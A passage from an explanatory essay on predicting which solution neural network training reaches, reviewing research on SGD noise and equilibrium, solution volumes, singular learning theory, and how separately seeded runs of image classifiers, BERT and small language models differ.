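If the noise is bell-shaped and equally strong in every direction and place, the energy is proportional to the loss and we recover exp(−L/T). In general, the energy isn't proportional to the loss, and the set with the lowest energy need not have the lowest loss. Azizian and colleagues also study a model in which the noise grows in proportion to the loss, as other researchers have observed in experiments on deep networks. In that model, the fraction of time training spends near a minimum depends more on the minimum's flatness than on its depth.

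The theorem assumes some noise in every direction at every point. The w₁ + w₂ model violates this condition, and so does plain SGD on any network with more weights than training examples. Azizian and colleagues checked their prediction on a standard test function of two variables, whose nine critical points can be listed by hand. They note that estimating the energies in other settings remains an important challenge. Without the energies, the theorem gives the form of a forecast but can't be used to compute one.

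### Graph colouring and an ideal gas

A process can also break detailed balance and still behave almost exactly like one that obeys it. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization*, Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023) compared two methods for colouring a graph (a set of nodes joined by links) so that no two linked nodes share a colour. They used five colours, and built each graph around a hidden colouring with no clashes, with an average of 19 links per node.

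Both methods repeatedly pick a random node and propose a new colour for it. The Metropolis method, a standard way to sample from the Gibbs distribution, accepts the change if the number of clashes doesn't rise, and accepts it with probability exp(−ΔE/T) if the number rises by ΔE. The SGD-like method has no temperature. It counts clashes on a random fraction of the links, the equivalent of a batch, and accepts the change if that count doesn't rise.

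Angelini and colleagues matched each temperature to the batch fraction that produced the same number of clashes on the long plateau before the hidden colouring emerged. For example, a temperature of 0.49 matched a fraction of 0.92. At matched settings, the two methods also approached the plateau at the same rate and took about the same average time to find the hidden colouring, on graphs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes. The SGD-like method doesn't satisfy detailed balance, although it seems to satisfy an averaged version.

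The agreement in search times is striking because the matching procedure does not guarantee it. But the SGD-like method recolours single nodes without computing a gradient, and its batches contain around nine tenths of the data, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. A method that behaves like the Metropolis method also may not reach equilibrium, because the Metropolis method itself gets trapped in poor, glass-like arrangements below a temperature of about 0.454. The SGD-like method got trapped in the same way with a batch fraction of 0.95.

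Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, tested the analogy with thermodynamics on real networks. They used scale-invariant networks, whose output stays the same when we multiply all the weights by the same positive number. Many modern networks are partly scale-invariant because their normalisation layers rescale the signals passing through them.

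In a scale-invariant network the gradient is always at right angles to the weights, taken as one long vector. Every gradient step therefore makes the vector slightly longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The two effects balance at a radius r given by

r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ)

where d is the number of weights, λ is the strength of the weight decay and σ² is the noise variance per direction at a radius of 1. If we call λ the pressure and r²/2 the volume, and define a suitable temperature from the noise, this becomes pV = RT, the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas. The constant R is (d − 1)/2.

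Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a slimmed-down version of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 43,692 weights. Each run lasted a million steps at a fixed learning rate, with batches of 128 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The measured radius followed the formula closely except at large learning rates and strong weight decay. They also tested a relation between the entropy of the weights and the training settings:

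(change in entropy per unit of log η) − (change per unit of log λ) = (d − 1)/2

The two sides agreed to within about 3%, after smoothing of noisy entropy estimates.

These tests support some kind of steady state, but they are little evidence of which solution a run finds. The radius formula follows from the balance of lengthening and shrinking, without any thermodynamics. The radius also doesn't affect the output of a scale-invariant network, which depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The entropy relation holds for any energy, provided that this direction depends on the learning rate and weight decay only through their product. Each entropy estimate used 1,000 snapshots taken 25 steps apart in a single run. It measures how widely the weights vary around the place that run reached, and cannot show that other runs would reach the same place.

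Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that in real networks the energy is an unknown function like Chaudhari and Soatto's Φ. Researchers have an explicit formula only for special cases, such as the one Kunin and colleagues derived for linear regression. Sadrtdinov's team could therefore check that training minimises a free energy only in simulations with artificial, even noise.

Noise may also affect the outcome less than this work suggests. Corlouer and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several tables of weights in turn. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and SGD noise slowed each stage of learning without changing the order. The long-run distribution for each pattern was approximately a Boltzmann distribution when the targets contained random error, but otherwise shrank to the single point that gradient descent reaches without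 noise. The mathematics assumes a special arrangement of the weights, but experiments without it gave qualitatively similar results.

Corlouer and colleagues also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2024) on image networks and transformers trained on fresh data at every step. Runs that switched from high to low noise partway through ended at the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. If this holds for large language models, an accurate theory of SGD noise would remove little of our uncertainty about where their training ends up.

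### Runs that stop before equilibrium

Even a correct long-run distribution is useful only if training lasts long enough to approach it. In the example with two valleys, a run that starts in B needs on the order of e²⁰ steps, or about 500 million, to cross to A. A language model that trains on ten trillion fragments of text in batches of ten million takes only a million steps. Nearly every run of that length that began in B would still be there at the end, although the long-run distribution favours A by 22,000 to 1. Similarly, before 1998 equilibrium favoured a crystal form of ritonavir that had not yet appeared.

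Researchers disagree about how serious the delay is. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that practical training lasts only a few epochs, but they suggest that SGD approaches its long-run distribution quickly with small batches or large learning rates, citing a 2017 result by Raginsky and colleagues. Azizian and colleagues conclude that this result gives no useful guarantee for SGD. The result concerns Langevin dynamics with added noise, and when that noise is as weak as SGD's, the time to converge grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. Their objection seems decisive against applying the proof to SGD, but some real networks may still converge faster than anyone can prove.

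Some quantities can settle while others remain far from equilibrium. In the two-weight model, the sum settles while the difference does not change. Window glass has a steady temperature despite its frozen disorder. A large network could likewise have a steady loss and radius and a well-defined temperature while having explored only a tiny part of the solutions available to it.

Practitioners also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. This lowers the temperature and, if done too fast, can trap a run much as rapid cooling produces glass. When the learning rate shrinks towards zero on a suitable schedule, SGD provably settles into one connected set of critical points. Azizian and colleagues explain that the set it reaches depends crucially on where the run started, and they know of no result that gives the probability of reaching each set.

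Most of these results also concern plain SGD, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam or a related method. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and uses them to set the direction and size of its next step. It therefore filters the gradient noise differently for each weight. The next step also depends on the stored averages, so the weights alone don't fully describe the state of training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave Adam, and SGD with momentum, to future work.

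Finally, the training data change between stages. Huang and Deng caution that the loss is not strictly an energy, because it depends on the data and typically shifts as the training procedure changes. Each new dataset gives a new loss and a new long-run distribution over the network's weights.

If fine-tuning ran to equilibrium, the result would depend only on the fine-tuning data, the loss and the training settings. A network pretrained on trillions of tokens would end up no different from one that started with random weights. Developers spend enormous sums on pretraining because its effects persist through fine-tuning.

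## Can the volume of solutions tell us which one training finds?

Even if training stops far short of equilibrium, we might still be able to predict its outcome from the volume of solutions. Gas released from a bottle into an empty room soon fills it, because nearly all the possible arrangements of the gas molecules are spread out. This happens long before the gas could have passed through more than a tiny fraction of those arrangements.

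The volume hypothesis is a similar claim about neural networks. Many weight settings fit the training data, but some of the functions they compute occupy far more of weight space than others, and training tends to find the functions with large volumes. If this is right, we could predict the result by imagining that we drew weights at random, discarded any that failed to fit the data, and counted how often each function turned up. The architecture and the data would largely determine the outcome, and the details of SGD would matter much less.

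The two-weight model shows how volumes can differ. Suppose it now outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and "no" otherwise, and its one training example is the input (1, 1), labelled "yes". If we draw both weights from a bell curve centred on 0, half of the draws fit the example. Of those, half have two positive weights and output "yes" for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A quarter output "yes" only for (1, 0), and a quarter only for (0, 1). None output "no" for both. Three functions therefore fit the training example, and one has twice the volume of each of the others.

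### A million training runs

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared training with random sampling in much larger networks. In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each learned to sort MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into odd and even. Each run used 10,000 training images and stopped after the first pass with no training errors. The researchers then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images and treated each possible pattern of answers as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained a million networks this way and drew another million functions from an approximation to random sampling.

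The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. Their probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and random sampling misclassified 1.61%.

More than half of the 10³⁰ functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, so if every function were equally likely, we would expect a trained network to do no better than a coin toss. Choosing weights at random gives a very different result because simple functions have much larger volumes. Roughly, a simple function requires fewer of the weights to take particular values, so the rest can vary freely. Counting the possible goals of a future AI could mislead in the same way if each goal is treated as equally likely.

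Part of the agreement between the two methods may be less impressive than it looks. Both classify about 98% of images correctly, and Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so two methods that struggle with the same few images will produce the same common patterns of answers. But a similar error rate doesn't guarantee a match. The neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to training an infinitely wide network in infinitely small steps, had an error rate of 1.69% in their tests, yet it never produced some functions that together made up about a third of SGD's probability.

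A more serious limitation is that Mingard and colleagues used a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, because drawing random weights until they fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long. The agreement also weakened when they gave a random label to 20% of the training images. The functions that both methods found then covered 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under SGD, and SGD made more than twice as many test errors. They attribute this to the volumes becoming less unequal, which lets other influences have more effect.

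Training settings also affect the test error. With the Adam optimiser and a different loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased it from 1.13% to 2.67%. The volume of a function doesn't depend on the batch size, so volume can't explain that difference. Mingard and colleagues regard such effects as secondary because they want to explain why networks do well on new data at all, and a change of one or two percentage points is small for that question.

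### Guessing the weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, guessed networks' weights by drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network classified all its training examples correctly. The networks were versions of LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights, and the training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes. The guessed networks reached a test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, even though a network of this size can fit such a small training set and still get every one of 10,000 test images wrong.

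Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. They acknowledged that SGD would otherwise do much better, since most guessed networks have a higher loss. This restriction hides one of the main things SGD might contribute, which is moving networks to a part of weight space that guessing rarely reaches.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks per method and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights lay between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did about as well as before.

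This happens because large weights produce large outputs. Once a network with large starting weights classifies its training images correctly, its loss is already close to zero. The gradient is then tiny and the weights almost stop changing, so the boundary between the two classes stays close to some of the training images. With smaller starting weights, SGD continues to move the boundary away from them. The size of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by the same positive number doesn't change which class they choose.

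The same effect appears in the two-weight classifier, where training always raises both weights equally. If we stop every run as soon as it fits the example, the runs that started with the wrong answer end with w₁ + w₂ just above 0, with one weight positive and the other negative. Only a quarter of all runs then answer "yes" to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), compared with half of the guessed models. But if we use a standard classification loss, which keeps falling as the output grows, and train for long enough, every run ends up answering "yes" to both, even though the volumes are the same in all three cases.

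Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly. In almost every case, further training improved their test accuracy. This is strong evidence that SGD has a bias of its own in these small problems, because it leaves the typical solutions even when it starts among them.

The architecture still explains a good deal of the preference for simple functions. Guessing reached 82.8% from 16 images without using a gradient, and *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes such results to how weights determine a function. In its experiments, guessing also succeeded with a different loss, but not with an architecture designed to lack this preference. So at least some of the preference exists before training begins.

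Researchers disagree about how this preference changes with network size. Peleg and Hein found that making networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly affected guessing, while making them deeper hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which the product of several tables of weights must match a partly known table. There, the volume hypothesis provably fails when the networks are wide relative to their depth, and holds when they are deep relative to their width.

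### Does more data help the hypothesis?

Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A classifier that tossed a coin for each answer would fit 32 two-way labels about once in 4 billion attempts, and each additional label halves that chance. Real training sets are far larger, so we might learn little about them from the experiments with 32 images.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measured volumes for training sets of up to 600 images with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each of which could only be +1 or −1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is less likely to accept a move to a common combination than to a rare one:

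probability of accepting a move = min(1, estimated number at the old combination / estimated number at the new one)

After each step, the algorithm raises the estimate for the combination it is at. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative volumes. It can therefore measure the volume of networks that fit all 600 images without relying on luck to find them. The largest case took 645 hours of computing.

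Among the networks that fit all the training images, one test accuracy was far more common than the rest. For the smallest network, the table compares this typical accuracy with the accuracy Pakman and colleagues got with gradient descent on the whole training set. Fashion-MNIST is a similar collection with pictures of clothing.

| Training images | MNIST, typical solution | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical solution | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
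|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. They suggest this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets. In many of Yang's models, the most common accuracy among low-loss networks was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD.

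The trend is real but less clear than this conclusion suggests. On MNIST, the gap in the table falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5, but the ratio of the typical solution's errors to gradient descent's rises from 1.7 with 30 training images to 2.2 with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. In one of the deeper networks, even the gap in percentage points grew, from 8.3 with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. We can't tell from these results whether the gap would close with millions of examples, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

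We can't yet measure the volumes of all the possible solutions for a language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) starts from a trained small language model, Pythia 31M, and estimates only the volume of nearby weight settings that behave almost identically. This gives the volume of a solution that training has already found, but predicting which solution training will find would also require knowing the alternatives and their volumes beforehand.

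The image experiments tested networks on pictures from the same collections as the training data, but we most want to forecast how networks will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set, so whether good solutions have large volumes can't depend only on the network and its training data. A function could have a large volume and answer ordinary test questions correctly but still behave badly on unfamiliar inputs.

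### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to calculate volumes from the shape of the loss. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is lowest at w = 0. We accept any value of w that gives a loss below some small tolerance.

If the loss is w² and the tolerance is 10⁻⁴, the acceptable weights run from −0.01 to 0.01, an interval 0.02 wide. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, an interval 0.2 wide. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the widths to 0.0002 and 0.02, so the second interval goes from 10 times as wide as the first to 100 times as wide.

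In these examples, the width is proportional to the tolerance raised to a power, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. This power is the learning coefficient, written λ. For small tolerances,

volume ∝ tolerance^λ

up to a slowly varying factor. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as we demand a better fit.

In a model with many weights, each direction in which the loss rises like w² adds 1/2 to λ, and each perfectly flat direction adds nothing. The original two-weight model, with loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², therefore has a λ of 1/2. More complicated valleys can have other values, which mathematicians calculate with tools from algebraic geometry. Ordinary measures of flatness use the curvature at the minimum, which is zero for w⁴, so they can't distinguish a w⁴ valley from a perfectly flat one. For this reason, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction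 to the theory, argues that generalisation depends on more than how broad the basins are.

Bayesian inference shows how volume competes with loss. After n training examples, it gives each weight setting a probability proportional to a prior, which represents our beliefs before seeing the data, times exp(−nL), where L is the average loss per example. This distribution, called the posterior, is a Gibbs distribution with temperature 1/n, so adding data has the same effect as cooling. SGD doesn't sample from the posterior exactly because SGD's noise is uneven.

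Consider one region of weight space whose lowest loss is L. Within it, settings with a loss more than about 1/n above the lowest contribute little, because the exponential makes them improbable. The remaining settings have a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The total probability of the region is therefore roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × (1/n)^λ

Its free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of this quantity:

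F ≈ nL + λ log n

As in physics, the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term favours a low loss and the second favours a large volume. As the amount of data n increases, the first term grows much faster than the second, so the most probable solutions shift from simple ones with a low λ to more accurate ones, even if those are more complex.

Suppose solution B has a loss lower than solution A's by 0.001, but a λ higher by 5. B has the lower free energy when

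0.001 × n > 5 × log n

which, for training sets of realistic size, means above about 54,500 examples. The change is abrupt. At 50,000 examples A is about 60 times as probable as B, and at 60,000 B is about 150 times as probable as A. If networks behaved like this, a small increase in data could switch a network from one solution to another with a very different structure, and anyone who knew L and λ for both could say roughly when.

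### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this theory on a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Only one input is active at a time, with a random strength between 0 and 1. "Superposition" means representing more features than there are dimensions, which this network does by representing each input as an arrow in a plane.

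The network has only 18 weights, so Chen and colleagues could classify many of its critical points. In several of them, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, with a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher by 3/2 because three more quantities must take particular values.

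The free energy formula, calculated from the geometry of the loss, predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 training examples. This includes a correction for the prior, which gives lower probability to the hexagon's longer arrows. Without the correction, the formula would give about 445, so the neglected constants can matter a lot when there is little data. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each size, and found that the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, in good agreement with the prediction.

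They then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a square and others from random samples of the posterior for 100 examples. The loss typically stayed level and then dropped suddenly to another level. These levels matched the critical points in the classification, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. So training paused where the theory predicted, and SGD moved from simple solutions to more complex ones, as the posterior does when the amount of data grows.

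But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the best move according to the theory. Some runs instead went from the pentagon to a slightly improved version of it, which always outputs the average value for the ignored input. This version has the same λ as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss, 0.0618. According to the free energy formula, with the same correction for the prior, the hexagon is about 50,000 times as probable as this version at 1,000 examples.

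Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that SGD makes the move too rarely for them to have seen it. They propose a weaker link between SGD and the posterior, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior should make the same switch at some amount of data, but SGD need not make every switch the posterior makes. Their calculations support this for most of the moves they saw and are inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true, it only narrows the list of possible moves, and we still can't use it to predict which one a run will make, or when.

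### Large regions that training can't reach

The missing hexagon illustrates the main objection to using volume to predict which solution training finds. Training follows a path from its starting weights, and few paths may lead to a solution even if its volume is enormous. Frigg and Uffink make the same objection to typicality. Molecular collisions weaken that objection for water, but training has no obvious counterpart to them.

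Mingard and colleagues reply that a function with a vastly greater volume should normally also have a larger basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. The volumes in their experiments vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and barriers and uneven noise would have to be extraordinarily selective to cancel differences that large.

This argument doesn't require equilibrium. Mingard and colleagues compare it with the evolution of RNA molecules, which are chains of chemical units that fold into shapes. Some shapes result from far more sequences of units than others, and evolution tends to reach those shapes first, even if a rarer shape would work better. The researchers stopped training each network as soon as it fitted the data, so their experiments also measured which functions training reaches first.

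The reply is convincing when the differences in volume are huge and we only want to know the broad outcome, for example that a network trained on 10,000 digits will classify most new digits correctly. It is much weaker when the choice is between a few solutions that all fit the data well. In the two-weight classifier, one function has only twice the volume of the others, and how often we get it depends on how long we train. In Chen's network, odds of 50,000 to 1 did not determine where SGD ended up, though that network is tiny and a larger one may have more ways around a barrier.

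Many questions about large language models are of the harder kind. Reizinger's transformers all learned their training strings equally well but differed on openings such as "abaa". To predict such a difference from volume, we would need to identify the competing solutions, estimate the volume of each, and know whether training can reach them. Chen and colleagues could list the solutions because their network had 18 weights and a loss they could write down exactly. Nobody has such a list for a large language model. Researchers can estimate λ for transformers, but only for weights that a training run has already produced.

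## How much do separately trained networks differ?

Researchers can train the same network several times and compare the results, even without a list of the possible solutions. This is the most direct way to measure path dependence, which is how much the final network depends on the route training took and not only on the data and objective. If every run ended with the same network, the route wouldn't matter, and we could predict the next result from one finished run.

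How much the runs differ depends on whether we compare their weights, their behaviour or their internal mechanisms.

### Weights in a different order

Two training runs with different seeds almost never end with the same weights, but some of the difference may come only from permutation symmetry, which means that the units in a layer can be reordered without changing the network's output. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings.

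A network with one input x and two ReLU units always outputs x if the first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 and the second unit's are both −1. When x is positive, only the first unit is active, and it contributes x. When x is negative, only the second is active, and it also contributes x. Swapping the two units gives a network with different weights that still always outputs x. But if we average the weights of the two networks, every weight becomes 0, so the output is always 0.

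Researchers often compare two networks by mixing their weights in this way:

mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along a straight line from B to A. The loss barrier is the most that the loss along this line rises above the loss at its ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are "linearly mode connected", where a mode is a low-loss solution.

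The swapped units show that two networks can have a high barrier between them and still compute the same function. By contrast, the solutions of the two-weight model have no barrier between them, since they lie on a straight line of zero loss, but they give different outputs on (1, 0). A barrier is therefore a clue about whether two networks differ, but we still have to check their behaviour.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments that found curved paths of constant loss between image classifiers trained from different starting weights, although the straight lines between them crossed regions of higher loss. So it may be wrong to picture the solutions as separate valleys. But a path between two solutions doesn't help us predict which one a run will reach, because training may never follow it.

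### When two copies of a run part ways

Frankle and colleagues tested when the outcome of a training run becomes settled. They trained an image classifier for a number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders and image alterations. They then measured the error along the straight line between the finished copies, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

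For every network except the smallest, copies made at the very start of training ended with a barrier between them, where the error rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared if the split came after 3% of training for ResNet-20, which has 274,000 weights, and after 1.5% for VGG-16, which has 14.7 million. The split had to come later for two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs: after 20% of training for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3.

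Copies split later in training also have less time left to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving every pair of copies the full number of training steps after the split, and the results were the same.

In that experiment, the two copies saw data in different orders for the rest of their training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, instead gave both copies the same data in the same order and made a single small nudge to the weights of one copy. In ResNet-20, changing one weight at the start produced a large barrier at the end. Nudges of the same size had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large nudges, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

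The barriers probably reflect real differences between the networks, not just a different ordering of their units. Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as they could, and the barriers didn't shrink. This is not conclusive, because the matching method doesn't always find the best order, but it does reduce barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, where we would expect ordering to be a bigger problem. The networks' internal signals also differed more when the barrier was higher.

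The title refers to chaos theory, in which small differences grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in both the barrier and the distance between the weights, and found it in neither. They made training more stable by using a wider, shallower network and increasing the learning rate more slowly at first, but even both changes together didn't remove the sensitivity at the start of training.

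This sensitivity limits how well anyone could predict the outcome from partial knowledge of the starting weights. In the two-weight model, a small error in the starting weights causes an equally small error in the forecast, but in ResNet-20 an error in a single weight can change which solution the run reaches.

Fine-tuning is usually far more stable than training from scratch, because it starts from weights that training has already organised. But more pretraining doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the copies from the last checkpoint had the largest barriers between them. The researchers saw a similar effect when fine-tuning OLMo, a more recent language model, on maths problems.

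### A hundred copies of BERT

Networks with equal test scores can behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) demonstrated this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the 110-million-weight version of BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. Every run began with the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

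On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. One such shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. The table shows four kinds of question in which the second sentence never follows, so this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

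| First sentence → second sentence | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

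Random guessing would score 50%. On the first three kinds of question, some models nearly always took the shortcut and others usually avoided it, but every model failed on the last kind. The runs were also reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. Separate runs don't always differ on unfamiliar inputs, and it is hard to know before testing which inputs they will differ on.

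McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that attract training equally, so the seed determines which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later supporting evidence from Juneja and colleagues, who compared the weights of the same 100 models. The models that resisted the shortcut lay in one low-loss region and those that took it lay in another, so in this case the barrier between the regions corresponded to a difference in behaviour.

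*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which separately trained networks differed on stress tests, which are test sets built to expose particular weaknesses. In one of them, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call the problem underspecification, because the training data and the ordinary test score don't single out one model.

Some of the difference in test scores between runs is luck, because two equally good models will rarely get the same number of questions right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences. It reports 1,000 runs for each of two sizes of BERT, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated real variation was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24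 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. Luck with the questions can't explain scores that range from 0% to 66%.

### Language models across seeds

The BERT models shared their pretraining, so those experiments couldn't show how much separate pretraining runs differ. *PolyPythias* provides the most detailed public evidence on this for small text generators, with ten full pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

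Overall accuracy was consistent between seeds in 48 of the 50 runs, but the answers to individual questions were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions and different answers to 37.5%, even if their overall scores were equal.

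Models this small get many questions wrong, so some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing rather than from different beliefs or skills. Agreement can also be misleading: kappa was higher, about 0.7, after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, but the researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answer by default at that stage.

The two exceptional runs were both at the largest size. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped sharply. Looking back, the researchers could see from summary statistics of the weights that these runs had left the usual course long before their scores fell. But they needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to reliably predict a run's final performance.

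### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

The shape of the variation is hard to see with only ten runs per size. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. A run tended either to learn a method that worked for longer numbers or to fail at them.

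Another experiment tested grammar by training networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all the questions in the training data. The correct English rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary, "doesn't", is in the relative clause.

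Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks for each combination of size and training data. When the training sentences mostly favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which one. Changing the mix of training sentences altered the proportion of runs that learned the correct rule, but some runs learned the wrong one even with the most favourable mix.

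Reizinger's transformers also had to extend two rules to strings about which the training data contained no information. In the grammar experiment, though, ordinary changes of seed were enough to produce different results, without the researchers pushing the networks towards either extreme.

The same study also tested larger language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Retraining these from scratch many times would have taken too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training, 80 times for each setting. A tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The smaller model's runs split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or more.

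The groups in this split differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, since guessing among four options earns 25%. All runs of the larger model learned the format from the same data, but they also split when the data contained a smaller share of MMLU questions. Randomising two layers is also a milder test than a full new pretraining run.

The split did not show up in the training loss, whose distribution across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. The loss on MMLU questions did form separate clusters, so the split isn't merely a product of marking each answer right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues use these results to explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers see as models grow.

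When outcomes cluster like this, an average is a poor forecast. If 70% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is 70%, which no run achieves. The probability of each outcome is a useful forecast, but so far researchers have had to train many networks to estimate it.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the standard example of a task where networks give the same answers by different mechanisms. Numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small networks learn at least two algorithms for it. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, so we can follow them on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees.

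The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, a and b, using a standard formula from trigonometry and its counterpart for the sine:

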